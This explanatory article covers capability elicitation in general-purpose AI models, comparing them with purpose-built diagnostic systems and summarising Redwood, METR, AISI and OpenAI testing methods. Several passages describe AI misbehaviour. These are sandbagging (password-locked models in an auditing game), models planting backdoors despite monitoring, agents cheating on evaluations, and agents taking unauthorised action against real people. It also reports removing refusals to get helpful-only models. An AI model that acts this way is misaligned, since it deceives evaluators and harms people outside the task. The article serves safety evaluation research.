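# Capability elicitation in general-purpose AI models and the case for purpose-built systems

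## What is the difference between a general-purpose model and a purpose-built system?

Developers design, train and test a purpose-built AI system, or narrow system, for one stated task, such as scoring loan applications. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and its developers train it without a particular one in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, are a familiar example.

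The distinction affects what evidence of safety a developer can offer. The developer of a purpose-built system can write down in advance what the system is for, where people will use it and how it could do harm, then check the finished system against that description. A general-purpose model's developer, by contrast, discovers much of what the model can do only after training it.

Diabetic retinopathy is a convenient example because both kinds of system now check photographs of the eye for it. The disease is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it is a leading cause of blindness.

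### How developers make each kind

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The program analyses four photographs. One algorithm checks that they show the right area of the retina with adequate focus, colour and exposure. Separate detectors then look for lesions that doctors associate with the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a verdict. The verdict is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months (ACP, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018).

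Almost all task-specific systems are built by supervised learning, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers collect inputs and the known right answer for each, called the "ground truth". For an eye-scan program, the inputs are photographs and the answers are specialists' grades. Training adjusts the program until it reproduces those grades, in the hope that it will also grade new photographs correctly. Developers must choose the task before they can start this process.

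Developers first train a general-purpose model by self-supervision, which means hiding some of the words in a vast body of text and training the model to fill them in. The hidden words serve as the answers, so nobody has to label data for a particular use. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language. Wang and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to representing meaning, but their argument relies on the same representation also serving for tasks the model was not trained on. They add that the developer of a task-specific system usually knows its final use and often works on it with the customer, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee.

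A general-purpose model's output can also vary in more ways than a purpose-built system's. In *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (2026), Patro, Agrawal and colleagues at the company Quantiphi count the "degrees of freedom" in an output, meaning the number of values in it that can vary independently for a given input. This number is small and fixed for a classifier but has no fixed limit for a chat model. A chat model given an eye photograph may return a verdict, a paragraph of reasoning, a treatment suggestion or a refusal, and a tester has to decide which of these to score.

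### Purpose, capability and tendency

A system's intended purpose is the use its developer states for it before anyone assesses it. The FDA document for IDx-DR specifies the users (health care providers), the patients (adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy), the condition (more-than-mild retinopathy) and the camera (a Topcon NW400). It also includes a warning that the program does not detect any other disease. The FDA form for EyeArt, a similar program, follows the same pattern and lists three cameras.

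When a system's purpose is fixed, a claim that it is safe, meaning that it will keep some harm within an acceptable limit in a given use, can be quite exact. For IDx-DR, the limits were pass marks that the trial's designers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The program had to flag more than 85% of patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those who did not (its specificity). The developers froze the software, ran the trial at ten primary care sites, and measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The claim covers only this disease, so the program did not fail at its stated purpose when it missed six of the eleven patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

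Nobody can write such a document for everything a chat model might do, so developers of general-purpose models often argue instead that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as give real help to a person building a weapon. This is an inability argument, which depends on the limits of the model's capabilities.

Capability is what a model can do at its best. It differs from tendency, or propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines as what a system "tends to do". *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, similarly distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

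Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. They begin with a standard model from educational testing. If a system has capability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $b$, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steeply it climbs. More capability never lowers the chance. With a tendency, too little and too much can both cause failure, so each task gets a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and $\theta$ now stands for the strength of the tendency:

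$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

The result is a hill, which the factor $A$ scales to a height of 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle one pays most. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

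In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) gave several chat models 516 eye photographs from a public Indian collection and asked whether each eye had diabetic retinopathy. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly identified 99.6% of the healthy eyes but only 67.4% of the diseased ones. This could mean that the model couldn't make out faint lesions, or that it could but leaned towards "normal" when the signs were weak.

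Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that without it, testers underestimate what people could use a model to achieve. *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models* (Ayhan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect of prompting on the same 516 photographs, using Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a rudimentary prompt, the model was right 64% of the time. Always answering "diseased" would have done better, since about 67% of the photographs show disease. A prompt with detailed clinical descriptions raised accuracy to 75%. When the researchers also included in the prompt ten healthy and ten diseased labelled photographs, each chosen for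 its resemblance to the one in question, accuracy reached 84%, still without any retraining.

A tester who stopped at 64% would have rejected a useful screening aid. If the skill were dangerous, the same mistake would make an unsafe model look safe, which is why *Declare and Justify* (2024) includes adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind safety arguments that rest on capability tests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore treats a capability evaluation as a search for an upper bound. The tester picks a measure of harm, builds a safe stand-in for the dangerous task (a proxy task), elicits the best performance on it, and uses that performance to estimate the harm by extrapolation.

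### Why one kind is easier to evaluate

Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian describe evaluations of task-specific systems as targeted, well-scoped and reproducible. They argue that evaluations lose all three properties when there is no task.

A *targeted* test measures what the system is for. IDx-DR exists to detect a disease, so the trial counted correct detections. Language models are originally trained to predict words, but hardly anyone uses them for that. Testers instead try to measure broad abilities such as reasoning or language understanding, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues describe the link between those scores and performance on a real task as "often quite tenuous".

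An evaluation is *well-scoped* if it covers the inputs and uses that the system will meet. The people who tested IDx-DR knew which patients and which camera to plan for. The program also checks whether images are usable, and it returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of 852 patients. A general-purpose model may be used to write both children's stories and legal documents, which carry different risks. The harm also depends partly on users and institutions, which a test of the model alone leaves out. The range of possible inputs is unlimited too. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a survey, describes an extreme case in which an earlier general model found signs of glaucoma in a photograph of a cat's eye.

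A result is *reproducible* if independent testers get it using the same data and measure. A general-purpose model's result also depends on the prompt, any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and whatever else a user has built around the model.

Nouyed and colleagues offer a way to check the last two points, because they varied the prompt and then repeated the test on a second collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned three specialised image models on the first collection: Google's MedSigLIP for medical images in general, EyeCLIP for eye images, and RETFound for retinal images.

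| Model and method | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2, five labelled examples in the prompt | 81.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, five labelled examples in the prompt | 85.1% | 75.4% |
| MedSigLIP, fine-tuned | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| EyeCLIP, fine-tuned | 85.8% | 72.8% |
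| RETFound, fine-tuned | 77.1% | 54.9% |

Giving the chat models the same prompt three times barely changed their scores, but changing the prompt had a larger effect. On the first collection, adding five examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's. So far, these results support Wang and colleagues.

The right-hand column complicates their picture, because the specialised models fell about as far as the chat models. RETFound flagged nearly every eye in the second collection as diseased, healthy ones included. Specialisation did not protect these models from unfamiliar photographs. What a purpose-built product can have, and these research models did not, is a written statement of the conditions under which its test result holds, down to the make of camera. (None of these figures can be set beside those of the IDx-DR trial, which used other patients and counted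 only disease that was more than mild.)

The study also shows that a tester can recover much of what Wang and colleagues consider lost. Once the tester fixes the task, the photographs and the prompt, a test of a chat model has a target and a scope, and other people can repeat it. The difficulty Wang and colleagues describe is greatest when a developer has to judge the model as a whole, before anyone knows what users will do with it.

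### Between narrow and general

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single prediction task is still a general-purpose model, not a purpose-built system, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning may improve the model at that task, but the model still relies on the broad internal representation that lets it do other things. Second, fine-tuning modifies a working model instead of building a new one. It can be done without knowing how the original was made, and without the original developer's knowledge. A task-specific system usually has to be built again from scratch for a new task.

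This view is about how to classify systems for regulation, and the EU's AI Act draws a similar line between the two kinds. Finding out how much of a model's original range remains after a given round of fine-tuning still requires experiments.

Models range from narrow to general, and RETFound sits somewhere in between. Its developers trained it by self-supervision, first on 1.4 million ordinary images and then on 1.6 million retinal images, according to *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025). They did not target a single disease, and other researchers adapt the model to whichever disease they are studying. RETFound was therefore built like a general-purpose model, but it has far fewer uses than a chat model because it takes only images and cannot do writing tasks such as drafting a contract.

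Like the general models, RETFound performs differently depending on how people adapt it. On the same 516 photographs, Ayhan and colleagues measured 84.9% accuracy after fine-tuning the whole model, while Nouyed and colleagues got 77.1% after fine-tuning part of it. When Nouyed and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, they got 86.8%. An accuracy figure for RETFound means little without the model version, the adaptation method and the patient group.

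Because of differences like these, some researchers conclude that developers should prefer narrow systems wherever they will do the job. Whether that follows depends on which safety claims each kind of testing can support. Testing a system against pass marks produces different evidence from searching for a model's best performance. A developer may want to claim that a system works safely in one clinic, or that a model could not help anyone do a particular kind of harm.

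## How do testers find out what a general model can do?

To claim that a model could not help anyone do a particular kind of harm, a developer needs to estimate the most the model could contribute. Redwood Research describes four steps for making this estimate for a particular deployment (a setting in which people use the model), starting with choosing a measure of harm and ending with extrapolating from a proxy task.

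### The four steps, with a crossword

Suppose a newspaper pays a prize each week for a correct solution to its cryptic crossword. The editor wants to know whether readers who can't solve such puzzles could win by using a chat model.

The editor first chooses a risk measure, here the number of next year's 52 puzzles that such a reader could complete with the model's help. Nobody has written those puzzles yet, so the proxy task is to complete 100 unpublished puzzles by the same setters. Published puzzles would be a poor choice because the model may have been trained on their solutions.

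The testers then try to get the model to complete as many of the 100 as possible. They improve the instructions, connect the model to a dictionary, allow several attempts and perhaps train it further. Suppose even their best version completes none.

The editor can start to extrapolate with ordinary statistics. If the model has a chance $p$ of completing any one puzzle, it fails all 100 with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3%. At a 3% success rate, the model would complete one or two of next year's 52 puzzles. But this estimate depends on two assumptions that the 100 results can't confirm: that next year's puzzles will resemble the test puzzles, and that no reader will get more out of the model than the testers did.

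Redwood's example is a model that writes software and might plant backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The risk measure reflects how many backdoors the model inserts over a deployment. As a proxy, researchers set coding problems in which the model tries to plant backdoors despite monitoring. A human team prompts the model to carry out promising attacks, and the researchers use statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of the risk in real use.

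### What users could do, and what the model might do

The editor's estimate would be wrong if a reader were better than the testers at using the model. To guard against this, testers can use what Redwood calls "human-bounding elicitation", in which a team stands in for the people who might misuse the model and tries to do at least as well as they could. Whether the team is good enough can be judged mostly by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it stood in for.

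Such a comparison goes out of date, because researchers keep publishing better ways to prompt, equip and train models, and no team can match the whole research community. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve and, if it has kept the model on its own servers, respond to worrying results. It can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

The model may also do something in deployment that it did not do in testing, even if no user tries to elicit it. Redwood calls guarding against this "generalization-bounding elicitation." In the crossword case, the model might give wrong answers because it learned to imitate people, most of whom can't solve cryptic clues. It might avoid anything that looks like cheating. It might also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in a way that conceals it. Testers therefore need a version of the model that does at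 least as well in testing as the original would in deployment.

### Ways to draw out performance

Prompting, which greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance on the eye photographs, requires fewer resources than the other techniques. Testers can reword an ambiguous instruction, ask the model to plan its work, or have it divide a long task into parts.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers put it in a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The tools may include a web browser or a command line, through which the model can operate a computer. A scaffold for crosswords might include a program that finds every word matching a pattern of letters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

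Testers can also let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are less independent. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that measures AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the mixed group.

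Retrying also helps only if testers can tell which attempt worked. Someone solving a crossword, for example, can check whether the answers fit together. When no such check exists, testers may take the most common answer or ask the model to choose among its own attempts.

Most companies train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may mean that the model refused the task, not that it was unable to do it. To get around this, testers use a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with any request. Anthropic used one when it tested whether Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released model refused, while the helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well short of the ability needed. The failed attempt is much better evidence about capability than the refusal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation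 Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result can mislead on its own, and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without their safety measures.

Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as it includes some dangerous tasks, but Redwood warns that it may miss underperformance confined to a few tasks. Testers can then fine-tune the model on the specific skill that worries them, in one of two ways.

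In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model on examples of the task done well. A few examples may be enough to remove a simple habit such as refusing. But expert demonstrations are expensive, and a model that copies people may do worse than one that works in its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to imitate those experts could have made them worse.

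With reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the better ones, so the model can find methods that no person would have demonstrated. The graders have to recognise good work, but they can take a week to assess something the model produced in five minutes. Training can't reward a method that the model never tries, so a tester may have to suggest one.

With both kinds of fine-tuning, it can be unclear whether the testers revealed a skill or taught it. Using different tasks for training and testing reduces the risk of teaching the skill, but a model could then underperform only on the test. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training may never correct it.

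### From METR's guidelines to current practice

With so many techniques available, testers have to decide which failures to fix and when to stop. METR (2024) published an example protocol that divides the tasks into a development set, on which testers practise elicitation, and a test set, which supplies the result. The accompanying guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making testers do all that work, so METR sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them.

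| Kind of failure | How it might look in a crossword | What the tester does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model solves the clues but enters the answers in the wrong format | Fix it even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may harm others | The model checks every answer so carefully that it runs out of computation | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and accept what remains |
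| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands the wordplay | Try to fix it on the development set, then leave it |

An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. Testers could stop working on the development set once they had dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types kept appearing.

METR also listed warning signs. An agent that scored 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs might have met an ambiguous task or a software fault. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set could mean that the testers had tailored their methods to the development tasks. A drop in the total score when testers excluded or repeated some runs was a sign of gaming the evaluation.

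Finally, the testers were to read every test run that scored below the maximum, explain why it fell short, and state that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggested that another team could later try to prove them wrong.

METR described all this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet used the method in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall naturally into the three groups. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers may also overestimate a model if they wrongly class failures as spurious.

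The AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol deals more with how to run elicitation as an experiment. Its staff had found that methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. Under the resulting checklist, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of training. They also report both failed and successful techniques in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The checklist also covers less scientific work, such as writing good prompts and noticing when a model is failing for a silly reason.

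The institute also uses these experiments to represent different kinds of attacker. A novice may manage only a simple prompt, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model and have experts judge the output. The difference can be large. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computation in training would have.

Governments have since come to agree on much of this advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance recommends three separate sets of test items: two to five items for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The Network calls tuning on the final items one of the most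 common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Keeping the sets apart leaves fewer items for the final test, which makes its result less precise. If the crossword editor had only 100 puzzles in all, perhaps 24 would remain for the final test. If the model failed all 24, the editor could conclude only that its chance of completing a puzzle was probably below about 12%. If the final test had 100 puzzles and the model failed them all, that limit would be about 3%. The Network adds that its percentages for dividing the items are a rule of thumb, and that testers with many items need not use most of them for tuning.

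Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which provider hosted it, since the same model can perform differently across providers.

METR's practice still resembles its 2024 guidelines. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in total. They check whether the agent had enough computation and whether it got its score by cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

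Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, has become a large part of testers' work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's approach, explains that a pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. Testers also read transcripts to find cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. No one can read every transcript of a large test, so evaluators use other AI models to pick out suspicious ones. The US standards agency NIST found that these models did best when given concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore, and it expects people to keep checking transcripts as well.

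Drawing out a model's dangerous skills can cause harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environments.

### Do companies test the strongest version?

Fine-tuning a model for a specific dangerous skill is expensive, and critics say that companies often skip it. Steven Adler, who according to Lawfare once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks. He said there was limited evidence that it had done so.

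One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases the model, because other people later build better scaffolds for it. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

The Financial Times reported similar concerns in April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for its misuse tests. It had also tested "checkpoints", or unfinished versions, instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

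In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which it promises to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. The framework relies on tests that staff can run quickly on each new model, with periodic "deeper dives" to validate them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Four months later, OpenAI published a study that included the missing kind of test. The company was about to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone could download and alter. Testing the models as released would have revealed little about what a determined attacker could turn them into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how dangerous the larger model could become in biology and hacking if a skilled adversary trained it for harm.

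They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. In this role, they used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing, and then to improve it in each field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist collections. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles with a hidden string of text to find.

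The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3. The choice of o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged it below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The training made a substantial difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the altered version beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing.

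The training did little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any task in simulated computer networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explained much of the contrast by examining each technique separately. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and the trained version didn't try to browse 74% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning and letting the model pick its best next step added no more than four percentage points. Majority voting did not help in biology. Repetition could eventually work on the hacking challenges, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for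 flaws might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably would not.

The biology result is more convincing than the hacking result. Many of the hacking failures were general ones, such as mishandling tools, wasting time or giving up too soon. Under METR's guidelines, testers would class some of these as spurious and either correct them or count the run as a success. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown software flaws, so a better-equipped team might have got better results from the model.

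OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models without significantly advancing what was possible, and OpenAI released it.

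These conclusions depend on the comparisons. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. This strengthens their finding that the added risk was small. The comparison with o3 is less cautious, because they did not train o3 further in biology or hacking either. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, the finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 would be less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious risk.

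OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, rather than a maximum, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. The company therefore adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out.

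## How much can testing miss?

If the best result from a round of elicitation is only a lower bound, a developer has to decide how large a safety margin to add to it. The right size depends on what kept the result down. Testers may have stopped the model too early, users may later equip it better than the testers did, or the model may have held back. Researchers can estimate the effect of stopping early fairly well by giving the same model more computation and seeing what changes. Their estimates for the other causes are much rougher.

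### Stopping the model too early

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and cap it to keep a test affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the cap used to make little difference. Older models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. When AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap on hacking tasks, they found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allowed.

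The July 2026 follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, also covers software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose by about 22% with a budget of up to 5 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million.

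HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, was the exception, as every model stopped improving on it within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving health advice gets little such feedback. A small budget is therefore likely to cause the largest errors in tests of programming and hacking, and hacking is one of the main dangerous abilities that developers test for.

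On the hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model succeeds at a rate $S_0$ with $B_0$ tokens, and each doubling adds $g$ points, its success rate with a larger budget $B$ is

$$S(B) = S_0 + g\log_2(B/B_0).$$

Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings, so the success rate would more than double, to about 42%.

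| Token budget | Doublings from 2.5 million | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | 0 | 20% |
| 10 million | 2 | 30% |
| 50 million | 4.3 | 42% |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 63% |

A gain of five percentage points per doubling of the token budget is realistic. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The gain must eventually shrink, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but a tester who stops at 50 million tokens can't tell at what budget that happens.

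Large token budgets cost testers more than attackers. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, a test of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $5,000. If the cost rose in proportion, the same test with a billion tokens per attempt would cost $100,000. An attacker with one target pays only for the attempts on that target. AISI mentions a recent model that has already used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

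Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200. On difficult tasks, this figure fell at first as the budget per attempt grew, then rose as more of the money went to attempts that had already gone wrong. The budget at which it was lowest is a reasonable guess at what a cost-conscious attacker would spend on each attempt, though a government might spend far more.

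A token cap also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

The increase is so large because longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a good deal. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human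 expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million would have made every model look incapable of it.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low token cap makes progress look slower too. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For scale, a 60% steeper trend would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. A developer that scheduled its tests by the slower trend could leave too long between them. These trends are averages, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

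AISI now runs models at several token budgets and looks for the point where more tokens no longer help them solve harder tasks. This requires tasks that are too hard for the model. Using 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on the capability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

### Improvements after the test

Even a test with an ample budget covers only the tools, methods and data that the testers had. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that other people can add later without changing the underlying model.

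An *inference gain* comes from using more test-time compute, as in AISI's studies. Goemans and colleagues are particularly concerned that this can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. With a method for combining many attempts, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Someone blocked by one company's safeguards may therefore be able to get similar help from a weaker model that anyone can download.

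A *systems gain* comes from what people build around a model, such as scaffolds and tools, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for an espionage campaign. Most products built on leading models add little to what the models can do, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. But a scaffold costs far less to develop than a model, and once somebody publishes a good one, anyone can copy it.

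An *asset gain* comes from something the testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would, far more than the five- to twentyfold equivalent that AISI cites for elicitation. Only a few organisations, mostly governments, hold such assets, so asset gains matter little for a claim about lone criminals but could matter a great deal for a claim about what a hostile state could do with a model. A developer without the assets can't measure these gains.

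Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model remains the main constraint. Big Sleep and other well-known systems used the best or nearly the best models of their time, so good scaffolding may never make a weak model dangerous. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap improvements still let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only the best models reach the highest level.

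How reassuring the objection is depends on the model. If a model falls far short of a dangerous level after a well-funded attempt at elicitation, a better scaffold probably won't close the gap soon, but it might if the model falls just short. Nobody has good measurements of how much a typical scaffold improves a given model, and Goemans and colleagues call for more research on this.

In the meantime, they suggest estimating what a person with given resources and time could get a model to do, much as Redwood does with human-bounding elicitation. Developers would then watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques, and test again when a good one appeared. They could also try to forecast improvements. Forecasting looks most promising for test-time compute, where performance follows fairly regular curves, and least promising for restricted assets.

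### Abilities that a model conceals

Extra computation and better tools may not help if a model is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used a contest between two teams of researchers from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether evaluators could spot sandbagging.

The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They did much better with the password, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

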